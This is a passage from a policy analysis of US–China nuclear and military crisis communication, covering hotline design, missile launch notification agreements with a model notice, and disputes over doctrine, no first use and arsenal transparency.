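The other reason is that a safety line may make it less risky for American forces to operate close to China. Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister, argued in Singapore in 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to keep out of China's waters and airspace. Zhang objects to what he sees as an American habit of creating a crisis and then demanding help managing it, and cites Pelosi's visit as the clearest example. In June 2026 the Chinese military made a similar complaint about "close-in reconnaissance" in its account of a friendly meeting on maritime safety, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’*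 (2026).

The argument resembles the claim that seat belts encourage fast driving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States flies 1,000 patrols a year near China and one of them ends in a collision. If one collision in 10 leads to fighting without a reliable line, and one in 25 does with it, the line reduces the expected number of fights per year from 0.1 to 0.04. It would make war more likely overall only if the United States responded by flying more than two and a half times as many patrols, or by accepting more than two and a half times the risk on each.

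An increase of that size seems unlikely, because the Pentagon sends these patrols to collect intelligence and assert a legal right of passage, and a hotline changes neither purpose. But Beijing objects to the patrols themselves as well as to the accidents, and better communication would not remove that conflict of interest. If a hotline made Washington even slightly more willing to fly the patrols, China would see that as a harm, however much safer each flight became.

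The record gives the Chinese argument little support. If silence made American forces cautious, encounters should have become calmer while the talks were frozen. But the Pentagon's 2025 report describes "highly elevated" numbers of Chinese intercepts of US aircraft and ships from 2021 to 2023, and an apparent fall in 2024, after the talks resumed. Intercepts reflect only what Chinese pilots do, so a fair test would also need a count of American patrols. Better relations after the November 2023 summit could have caused both the resumption of talks and the fall in intercepts. In 2024 Chinese pilots kept making dangerous passes at allied aircraft, in one case dropping flares across the path of an Australian helicopter. This suggests that Beijing can choose whom to harass, and that some of these incidents are deliberate and could not be resolved by a phone call.

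The United States replies that contact should not depend on the state of the relationship. Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy in 2026 that Washington wants communication to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", according to *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, published by the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The *Liberty* case shows why this is sound advice for a crisis, but Washington has not always followed it. After the EP-3 incident, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted military contacts with China. When the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, the American delegation said that US forces would go on flying and sailing wherever international law allows. Americans can fairly cite this as proof that the patrols do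 not depend on the talks, but to a Chinese officer it confirms that talking brings no restraint in return.

### Designing the line

Central control would be less of an obstacle if the two governments acknowledged messages separately from answering them. A duty officer needs no political guidance to confirm that a message has arrived, name the superior who will receive it and give a time by which a reply will follow. For example, the two sides could promise an acknowledgement within 15 minutes and a first substantive reply within three hours. Meeting those deadlines after the EP-3 collision would have given Prueher a response nine hours sooner, even if the first reply had confirmed only that the crew was alive.

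A promised reply time also makes silence more informative. At present, an American official whose call goes unanswered cannot tell whether the Chinese side is refusing to answer, deliberating or unable to receive the call. If both sides normally acknowledged messages within minutes, a missed deadline would be a warning sign.

Text suits a crisis line better than voice. It leaves a record, gives translators time and lets cautious leaders approve every word. A voice call is faster once it begins and allows questions, but both speakers need interpreters, and a careless phrase is hard to withdraw. The governments could use text messages to establish the facts and a call when someone has authority to bargain.

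The line should connect offices that are staffed at all hours, because individual officials can be removed. The Chinese Communist Party expelled Wei and Li Shangfu in 2024 on corruption charges. Each government would also need written rules on who may send a message and what that person may say without seeking approval. On the Chinese side, the duty office should report directly to the Central Military Commission, since a message that starts at the Defence Ministry has to go through more steps to reach the commission.

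Confirming who sent a message has become harder since 1963. Video calls once offered some proof of identity, but AI can now imitate a general's face and voice. Kahl recommends verifying messages. The two governments could do this by exchanging secret keys in person, as Washington and Moscow did through their embassies, and using them to sign each message. For the most serious messages, the receiver could also ask for confirmation through a second route, such as the embassy.

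Frequent tests help staff find faults before a crisis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a link breaks once every 100 days on average and nobody notices until the next test. With monthly tests, each fault lasts about 15 days, and the link is down roughly 13 percent of the time. Daily tests cut this to half a percent. Tests also get staff used to answering, and because the messages are routine, neither government has much reason to stop the tests in protest.

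Keeping the line working through accidents and attacks is the most expensive requirement. The original US–Soviet cable ran through several European countries, where a bulldozer and a farmer's plough each cut it, and the two governments later added satellites. A cyberattack could disable a modern link, and in a war over Taiwan either side might damage the satellites that carry it. To withstand such damage, the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, proposes a global system called CATALINK, which would use simple devices and a network of radios that relay messages without the internet. Its designs would be open so that every government could check them for hidden flaws. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three of the institute's staff, discusses the planned line for AI incidents.

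Even a perfect link would leave little time to communicate during an apparent nuclear attack. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, so a 15-minute acknowledgement would use up half the warning time. The most useful message is therefore one that the other side received before the launch.

### The memorandum and the working group

The memorandum promised at the September summit is meant to cover crisis prevention as well as communication. China's Foreign Ministry announced it in a one-page statement with few details, ABC News noted. The American statements after the summit did not mention it, according to Diário de Notícias.

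Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2–3 November. Cynthia Karras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. The Pentagon said they had agreed that practical communication measures were important and had discussed additional channels, but it announced no specific agreement.

News reports disagree about whether the group that met in November was new. Diário de Notícias calls the session the first meeting of a body created after the September summit. China's Defence Ministry called it the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The Chinese count is more convincing. A Crisis Communications Working Group first met by video on 28–29 October 2020, the day before Milley's first call, according to a Pentagon release reprinted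 by Defense-Aerospace. In May 2024 the two defence ministers planned another session by the end of that year, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The dates of the second and third meetings are less clear. Reporters probably confused the group's first meeting since the September announcement with its first ever, as UA.News describes the November session both ways.

The two governments have partly swapped roles since the balloon incident. Beijing proposed the memorandum and is keen to finish it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover, according to a South China Morning Post report that Kommersant summarised on 16 November. Experts cited there consider the working group too junior to handle a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

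China's interest in the memorandum is easier to understand if China values "prevention" more than "communication". Zhang argues that any shared definition of crisis management must include both prevention and the control of escalation, and that prevention is more important. For Beijing, prevention could mean fewer American patrols and less support for Taiwan. American agencies could accept a better telephone procedure and still refuse those terms. They may be arguing about this, though the published reports do not say so.

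A narrower text would be easier to agree on. It could specify the offices, reply times and tests, and leave patrols to the separate talks on air and sea encounters. China would then have to accept a line without any reduction in American activity, which it has long resisted. In return, it could ask about American intentions, as it did in January 2021, without waiting eight days for an appointment.

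Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not announce a signing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. World Journal's *美防長與太平洋司令將到訪* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Paparo may soon visit China, but that Hegseth has faced pressure to resign since the Republicans lost the midterm elections. Paparo's trip would be the first by a US Pacific commander since 2015 and would give him a chance to settle with Yang how their headquarters would contact each other about Taiwan.

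## Giving notice of missile launches

A launch notice is a short message in which one government tells another when a missile or space rocket will fly, where it will start and where it should come down. Russia exchanges such notices with the United States and China. Washington and Beijing have no agreement to exchange them. In the summer of 2026, they argued publicly over how little warning China had given before one of its submarines fired a missile into the Pacific.

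### What the existing agreements require

The usual model is the US–Soviet launch notification agreement of 1988. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, even one that stays within its own territory. The notice must include the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads, will land. It is valid for four days, so a short delay or a cancellation requires no further notice.

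The agreement allows some secrecy. For a launch from a submarine, the side giving notice need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, and it can draw the impact area as large as it likes. Either side may end the agreement with 12 months' written notice.

Washington and Moscow reached this rule in stages. In 1971 they promised to announce launches that would leave their territory in the other's direction. A broader rule in a 1979 treaty never took effect. By 1988 both sides had put very similar wording into the draft of a larger arms treaty, START. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States proposed in mid-May to make that provision a separate agreement. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement on 31 May.

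The United States and Russia appear to have kept exchanging launch notices after New START expired in February 2026. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2025 report in which the State Department says the 1988 agreement does not depend on that treaty. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023, and it warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. Both governments keep compliance data largely confidential, so *Mitigating Miscalculation* infers from the lack of complaints that the exchange continued after the treaty expired. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also said in August that the two countries had fulfilled the agreement.

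In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed on a more ambitious plan, a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the two governments disagreed over missile defence and could not settle the centre's funding, liability and taxes.

China and Russia signed their own launch-notification agreement in 2009, and their defence ministers extended it for ten years in December 2020. McKeon and Melamed write in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that it reportedly requires less than the US–Soviet agreement. Still, Beijing has accepted the principle of regularly notifying another nuclear power, although Russia's missile defences worry it much less than those of the United States.

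The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, covers ballistic missiles and space launches. Its 145 subscribing states are supposed to tell one another the general class of the missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The code sets no deadline for these notices and does not firmly define which missiles count. China has never joined, and the largest members have not always complied. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, complaining that the United States and others sent none. The United States agreed to start in 2010, but only for "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*.

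### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw a large rocket climbing steeply on a path much like that of a missile from an American submarine. Even one missile could have been the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude might blind the radars.

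The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes Russian officers could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to a launch decision. Relations with Washington were good that winter, which made an attack hard to believe. Russia might have been less patient if the same track had appeared during a crisis.

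The 1988 agreement would not have helped, since it covered neither research rockets nor Norway. Norway had properly given notice, but the Russian bureaucracy failed to pass it from the office that received it to the radar stations. A US–China agreement could fail in the same way if, for example, a foreign ministry received a notice on a Friday evening and did not pass it to the military until Monday.

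### China's Pacific tests

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM with a dummy warhead from Hainan into the South Pacific, its first ICBM launch over the open ocean since 1980. Beijing said it had informed "relevant countries". The Pentagon confirmed it had received some advance notice and called this a step in the right direction, while Japan said it had received none. Alberque and his co-authors see the notice as a potentially positive shift for China, which had long resisted a formal arrangement with Washington.

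In the next test, on 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile into the Pacific. It was probably a JL-3, which can reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters. China notified the United States, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea beforehand, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). But a State Department official complained in The Straits Times' *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* that the message came only a few hours before the launch and lacked detail. Another American official later described it as "two hours' notice at best" in Bloomberg's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026).

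Outside accounts differ on where the missile landed. The EU consortium, relying on Taiwanese sources, places the impact about 300 km east of Tonga, while AAP's *Australia joins U.S.-led rebuke of Chinese missile launch* (2026) places it near Tuvalu.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments responded at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, 2026), they asked every country to announce launches of ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets at least 24 hours ahead. They also asked for the same details as under the Hague Code, plus clear warnings to ships and aircraft.

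China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the criticism the same day. In CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026), he called the July notice a goodwill gesture and said China was not bound by a code it had never joined. He also said China had conducted only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers, and the United States had conducted the most.

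China reportedly fired several ICBMs in December 2024, so Li's count of three makes sense only if he was counting tests over the open ocean. If so, the two governments disagree about which launches require notice, as well as how many hours of notice to give. The 1988 rule would have required China to announce the December launches too.

Experts have continued to propose a formal agreement. Bunn's *1st Step Opportunities for U.S.-China Actions to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), presented at an unofficial dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, listed a notification agreement among the steps that a summit could endorse. Plesch and Galileo, in Asia Times, called it the most obvious place to start. The leaders have not yet taken it up. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents who met in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks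 but did not mention launch notices.

### How much a notice changes

An example with invented numbers shows how much a notice helps an officer tell an attack from a test. Suppose that during a crisis 1 in 100 launches the officer detects is an attack and the rest are tests. The track looks hostile in 90 percent of attacks and 5 percent of tests. The other side sends a notice that matches the launch for 95 percent of its tests, and fakes one as cover for 1 percent of its attacks. The table applies these rates to 10,000 launches.

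| What the officer sees | Attacks | Tests | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any launch | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| A hostile-looking track | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| A hostile-looking track with a matching notice | 0.9 | 470 | 0.2% |
| A hostile-looking track and no notice | 89 | 25 | 78% |

The second row shows the officer's position without a notice system. Most hostile-looking tracks are harmless, because tests are much more common than attacks. A matching notice makes the risk very small. Even if the enemy faked a notice in 10 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent, the chance of an attack would rise only to about 2 percent.

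The last row shows a drawback of the system. Once notices are routine, a missing one is evidence of an attack, so a track that would have meant a 15 percent risk before now means 78 percent. In the earlier example of the frightened government, striking first looked better when the risk was above 60 percent, or above 20 percent if the enemy's missiles were easy to destroy. The missing notice raises the risk from below both thresholds to above both. If a clerk forgets to forward a notice, the two countries can therefore be in more danger than if they had never agreed to exchange notices.

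For this reason, reliability matters more than coverage. The system in the table covers every launch but misses 5 percent of tests, which leaves 25 harmless launches that look like probable attacks. If the two governments instead covered only half the launches, for example those of the longest-range missiles, but sent notices for 99 percent of the tests in that half, only two or three harmless launches would look like probable attacks. The hostile-looking tests outside the system would stay at 15 percent, because nobody would expect notices for them. This works only if the officer can tell quickly whether a launch is covered, so coverage has to depend on something sensors can detect, such as the launch site or the missile's speed.

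The example describes a single launch, but an attempt to destroy the American or Chinese arsenal would involve many missiles, and a notice for one would not explain the others. The example also assumes that tests continue during the crisis, but a government can postpone them. In August 2022 the Biden administration postponed a test of a Minuteman III ICBM while China was holding exercises around Taiwan.

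### What to include

ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles belong in any agreement because they can reach the other country's homeland. Shorter-range missiles are harder to include. China has many that can hit American bases in Japan and Guam, but it fires them often in training, and each launch is another chance for a notice to go missing. The two countries could add these missiles after notices for the longer-range ones have worked for a few years.

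The agreement should cover space launches from the start, even though there are many of them. If they were exempt, a government could avoid announcing a weapon test by calling it a spacecraft trial, as Beijing did with its 2021 glider. A US–Russian memorandum of 2000, which was never carried out, addressed this by requiring notice of all space launches and of any ballistic missile that flew more than 500 km and rose above 500 km. That distance threshold would cover many shorter-range missiles, so a US–China version would need a higher one. Space launches would also be a good way to practice giving notice, since their operators already warn aircraft and ships to stay clear.

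Exercises raise similar problems, because bombers taking off together can look like preparation for war. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1989 to give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year. The United States and China have a weaker arrangement, the November 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. Its original annexes cover announcements of security policy and the observation of exercises. The memorandum is not legally binding, and McKeon and Melamed say it is unclear how often the two militaries use it or how well it works.

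The two defence ministries could add an annex on missile launches to the memorandum without negotiating a new treaty, since they already added one on military crises in 2015. But a voluntary annex is easy to suspend, and China has a record of suspending military contacts over Taiwan.

In the example, the danger comes from a notice that fails to arrive when the other side expects one. If Beijing announced that it was suspending the system, American officers would stop expecting notices and would again put the chance that a hostile-looking track was in fact hostile at roughly 15 percent. Both sides would lose the system's benefit but avoid the worst outcome. It would be much more dangerous for Beijing to stop sending notices without saying so. Even a voluntary text should therefore require public warning before either side stops, and a binding one could copy the 12-month notice period in the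 1988 agreement.

Russia already exchanges launch notices with both the United States and China, so the missing agreement is between those two. They could fill the gap with a two-way agreement that uses the same format as the Russian ones, and still discuss it with Russia in the dialogue the three governments have promised. A three-way agreement has some appeal after Shenzhen, and it might let Beijing present the notices as a great-power arrangement instead of a concession to Washington. But it would be riskier, because a quarrel between any two members might interrupt notices to the third.

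### China's objections

Beijing's most serious concern is that advance notice would help the United States gather intelligence. Alberque and his co-authors report that China has resisted a formal agreement with Washington because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. The right radar can show, among other things, a missile's speed, how its stages separate and whether it releases decoys. American engineers could use such data to improve missile defences, which Chinese officials fear might one day stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. With two hours' warning, the United States may have no suitable ship or aircraft near the impact area, but 24 hours would give it a better chance of getting one there.

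Longer notice probably gives only a little help to those collecting intelligence on a test. China closed areas of sea and airspace around the July test, and anyone who reads such warnings can guess that a launch is coming. American satellites detect the launch in any case. The 1988 agreement also lets the sender keep the details vague by giving a four-day window and an impact area of any size. It does not require either side to share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits about its own performance. Washington and Moscow added that obligation in START, and a US–China agreement could leave it out.

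The United States could also give notice of its missile-defence interceptor tests, which China wants to know about. These tests alarm Beijing, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required ten days' notice of them, according to Alberque and his co-authors. Giving notice again would not limit American defences, but it would make the exchange look less like a way for the United States to gather intelligence.

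Li also accuses the United States of a double standard, saying it has failed in its own duty to give notice. Its record under the Hague Code before 2010 lends this some support. His point that the United States tests most often is a reason for China to want an agreement. If each side announced every launch, the United States would send more notices than China, and Beijing would probably learn more than it disclosed.

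A last objection is that goodwill gestures should not become obligations. Li told the Geneva meeting that China's "goodwill measures should not be held hostage to geopolitical calculations". Beijing may reasonably fear that each courtesy will become the minimum Washington expects next time, as happened between 2024 and 2026. But occasional notices give the other side little to rely on. An American officer who sees an unannounced Chinese launch cannot tell whether Beijing forgot to send a notice, chose not to or has something to hide.

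### A model notice

The notice below follows the 1988 agreement, with a few additions. It gives the number of missiles to avoid a problem with the India–Pakistan agreement of 2005, which allows several launches in one window. Alberque and his co-authors warn that this could feed fears of an attack hidden among tests. The sender also asks the receiving side to confirm that its early-warning centre has the message, a step that might have prevented the alarm in 1995. If no confirmation arrives by the deadline, the sender tries again through the embassy. After the launch, the sender ends the notice with a short message, so that the notice can't be used to explain a second missile.

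The duty offices that staff the crisis line could carry these messages, which would also give them regular practice. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| From and to | US duty office to Chinese duty office |
| Sent | 9 March 2027, 06:00 UTC |
| Missile | One land-based ICBM with one re-entry vehicle and no nuclear warhead |
| Purpose | Routine reliability test |
| Launch window | 08:00 to 14:00 UTC on each day from 10 to 13 March |
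| Launch area | Vandenberg Space Force Base, California |
| Direction | West-southwest |
| Impact area | Circle with a radius of 80 km, centred on 10° N, 166° E |
| Warnings to aircraft and ships | Issued; reference numbers attached |
| Receipt | Please acknowledge within 15 minutes |
| Confirmation | Please confirm by 20:00 UTC on 9 March that your early-warning centre has this notice |
| Closing message | We will report the launch within one hour, or a cancellation as soon as we decide on it |

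## Explaining nuclear forces and policies

A launch notice explains one flight, but to judge what a rival's arsenal is for, a government also needs to know how many weapons the rival plans to have, when it would use them and whether it hopes to escape retaliation. Washington and Beijing could explain these things in steps. The easiest is a joint statement, and the hardest is an American acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability, which no president has given.

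### Joint statements

When Bill Clinton visited Beijing in June 1998, he and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The pledge offers some protection against an accidental launch, because a missile with no target in the other country should come down somewhere else. But it is a poor guide to what either side would do in a crisis, because a crew can load new targets within minutes and no outsider can check which ones a missile's computer holds.

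In a joint statement in January 2022, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) repeated their detargeting pledges. According to the text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, each also intended to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use. The statement's best-known sentence was that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan had used it in his 1984 State of the Union address, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in Geneva the next year.

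Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the January statement, and Putin soon ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. The statement had not required him to give up anything, so signing it was no evidence of how he would behave. Other governments can still quote such statements back to a signatory that makes nuclear threats.

### What the three leaders declared in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed the sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev had adopted in Geneva, which says that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They did so in the fourth point of their declaration, as printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), where they also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International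 Criminal Court. The preamble adds a commitment to strategic stability and international security.

Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the three governments published nearly identical versions of the declaration, differing mainly in the order of the names. That is an improvement on May, when the White House's first account of the Beijing talks left out the phrase that mattered most to China.

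In remarks published in Xinhua's *Xi makes four points on how major countries should get along* (2026), Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" among the three countries. The declaration does not include this proposal. In the same remarks, he asked the major powers to communicate in advance on sensitive issues and not to challenge one another's red lines, so "prevention" may include American restraint over Taiwan, as it seems to in the military memorandum.

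One practical form for the mechanism would be a Chinese equivalent of the round-the-clock nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests this and notes that Washington used the centres on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the heightened US alert was not directed at Russia.

The declaration contains no timetable, weapons limits or means of verification. The three leaders did not mention a no-first-use policy, and China accepted no commitment on the size of its arsenal, on nuclear testing or on AI in nuclear command, as the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* points out. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from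 unprecedented summit* (2026).

Officials have since differed in tone about what comes next. Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told Interfax there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with Washington alone or with Washington and Beijing together. He also insisted that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, which would let Russia bring almost any military dispute into the dialogue. Five days later Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, said the foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects raised in Shenzhen, Life.ru reported, but neither he nor Ryabkov gave a date.

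### Briefings on doctrine and the 2023 talks

A briefing takes more effort than a statement because the other side can ask questions. A Chinese officer could ask whether American war plans treat China's early-warning satellites as targets. An American could ask whether the missiles in China's new silos carry warheads in peacetime, and how China would confirm an alarm before launching.

Officials may give rehearsed answers about nuclear forces and policies, and they may not know the real war plans. But listeners can compare the answers with exercises, budgets and satellite pictures over several years, and a government caught giving one false briefing will have trouble convincing them at the next. The five recognised nuclear powers have held their own dialogue since about 2010. According to Portal Obronny, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association sees no measurable arms control results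 from it.

The United States and China have held one recent round of bilateral nuclear arms-control talks, which Beijing called "consultations". Mallory Stewart of the State Department hosted Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, on 6 November 2023. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's forces and for steps to reduce risk. The meeting reportedly made little progress, and China did not agree to a second round before it suspended the talks in July 2024.

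China cited American arms sales to Taiwan when it suspended the talks, but it also had little to lose by leaving, because Washington was asking mostly about Chinese forces. Beijing would have more to lose if every session also covered a subject on which it wanted answers, such as how many missile interceptors the United States plans to have.

The United States and China still have some discussions about nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their officials met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings in 2026 to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. The allegation seems to have given both sides something to discuss even without a formal dialogue.

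### The dispute over no first use

When asked about its nuclear doctrine, China usually points to its no-first-use pledge, which dates from its first nuclear test in 1964. In 2024 it proposed that the five powers negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least issue a joint political statement, and it returned to the idea in a 2025 white paper. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that nuclear states should abandon policies based on first use and on winning a nuclear war, as Xinhua reported in *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

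If both sides trusted a no-first-use treaty, neither would fear a nuclear first strike or need to launch on warning. China can point to its long practice of storing warheads away from missiles, which is poorly suited to a surprise attack. It can also cite a 1994 agreement with Russia, in which the two countries promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, although Russia keeps the option of first use against others.

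The most common objection to a no-first-use promise is that nobody can enforce it. A government that is losing a war could drop it within an hour, and inspectors cannot verify what a government intends to do. American officials also doubt that Beijing would keep its own pledge in every case. In 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked Chinese territory with conventional ones. Beijing called this his personal view. China's missile silos raise a newer doubt, because a force that can launch within minutes no longer fits the earlier understanding that China keeps its warheads in storage.

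America's allies also object to a no-first-use pledge. Japan, South Korea and NATO members rely partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop an overwhelming conventional attack. Several of them lobbied against a pledge when Barack Obama considered one in 2016, and Joe Biden's administration rejected the idea as too risky in its 2022 nuclear review. An ally that lost confidence in American protection might build its own nuclear weapons.

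Beijing has a reason to take that last danger seriously. In the same October speech, Li complained that a non-nuclear state, plainly Japan, was accumulating plutonium and reconsidering its "Three Non-Nuclear Principles". A treaty that frightened Japan could lead it to abandon those principles.

A narrower American promise not to use nuclear weapons first against China's nuclear forces might meet part of China's concern. It would rule out the disarming strike that Beijing fears most, but keep the option of using nuclear weapons first against other targets, such as an invasion fleet. Chinese planners would probably treat the promise as a modest gain, because a warhead able to hit a fleet could also hit a silo. In return, China could clarify whether a conventional strike on a missile base would release it from its own no-first-use pledge, and whether the pledge holds in a war over Taiwan.

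### A promise not to interfere with nuclear command

The two governments could also promise not to attack, jam or break into each other's nuclear command and control. Each government would be telling its rival that it did not plan to blind the other side before a first strike. It would also be giving its own planners and military hackers an order to follow. The promise would be a bigger concession than a briefing because both sides would give up options they might want in a war.

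Deciding what to ban is difficult because a spy who wants to read messages and a saboteur who wants to block them both start by getting into the network. If the two countries banned only disruption, a defender who made the most alarming discovery, foreign code in the network, still could not easily tell whether it was there for spying or sabotage. A useful pledge would have to forbid entry as well, even though both intelligence services badly want to know how the other side's command system works.

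American missile defence plans could also prevent Washington from promising to stay out of command networks. In a joint statement of May 2025, summarised in Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*, Beijing and Moscow objected to "left-of-launch" operations, which stop missiles before they leave the ground. Washington cannot make that promise if it intends to stop missiles partly by disrupting those networks.

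Entanglement makes it hard to decide what the pledge should cover. Limiting it to equipment with a purely nuclear role would leave out satellites that also serve conventional forces. But if it covered everything with any nuclear role, a government could protect ordinary military networks by sending a few nuclear messages through them. The two sides could begin with the clearest cases, such as the links that carry launch orders, and describe them by type so that neither has to reveal where they are.

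Neither side could inspect the other for compliance, but each can search its own networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender finds one in five intrusions each year. A single intrusion would probably go unnoticed that year, but the defender would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of ten separate intrusions. The pledge would therefore discourage large campaigns more than isolated break-ins. A third country could have planted the code, so the side that finds it should ask about it over the crisis line before retaliating.

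### Exchanging numbers, and why China keeps them secret

In a data exchange, each side would tell the other how many warheads and launchers it has and what it plans to add. In 2024 the Biden administration disclosed that the American stockpile held 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. A Chinese figure would help American planners, who now have to guess how many Chinese silos contain missiles. They could count the silos from space but could not check the number of warheads without inspections.

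The "quantitative ambiguity" that Li Bin describes made sense when China had about 20 silo-based missiles. But it protects the force only while the missiles are also hard to find. Better satellites, radars and image-sorting software now help the United States locate mobile launchers, and accurate conventional weapons give it more ways to hit them.

The table uses invented numbers to show how better detection affects a small force. Each missile carries one warhead, and its chance of surviving the attack does not depend on what happens to the others. The last two rows add a missile shield.

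| Missiles | Chance that the attack destroys each one | Chance that the shield stops each survivor | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | No shield | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 95% | No shield | 1 | 36% |
| 100 | 95% | No shield | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 95% | 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 500 | 95% | 80% | 5 | 0.7% |

With 20 missiles that the United States could not easily detect, China could be almost certain of retaliating. If the United States could destroy 95 percent of the missiles it targeted, the same force would fail to retaliate more than a third of the time, and concealing the total number would not help. Building 100 missiles would restore most of the lost confidence. A Chinese planner who reasoned this way would want a larger arsenal even if Beijing had no new ambitions. The calculation cannot rule out that the silos also serve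 other purposes, such as discouraging the United States from using nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan.

Portal Obronny argues that China resists openness because of its doctrine, not as a bargaining position that a good offer could change. A state that promises not to fire first needs forces that can survive an attack, and published data could help an enemy target them. This is a strong argument for hiding locations but a much weaker one for hiding totals, since an attacker who learns that China has 600 warheads still doesn't know where to aim.

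Disclosing a total might do harm if many silos are empty, because an honest count of missiles would reveal that China was using empty silos as decoys. China could instead announce a ceiling, such as the maximum number of warheads it will have in 2032. The Pentagon could then stop planning for the highest imaginable figure, and China could still leave some silos empty without saying which. American intelligence would have years to look for signs that China was exceeding the ceiling, but it might miss them.

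### Who should cut first

Beijing insists that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first because theirs are larger. According to Digi24's *China respinge ideea de a participa la negocieri cu SUA și Rusia*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in August 2025 that three-way disarmament talks were unreasonable and unrealistic because the Chinese and American arsenals were not on the same level. A freeze would leave the United States with about six times as many warheads as China, and Beijing asks why it should make that gap permanent.

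The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat the condition in his Shenzhen remarks, but this is weak evidence that China's position had changed. Li had demanded "drastic and substantive reductions" from the largest nuclear power only a month earlier, and Ryabkov said after the summit that he understood China's position to be the same.

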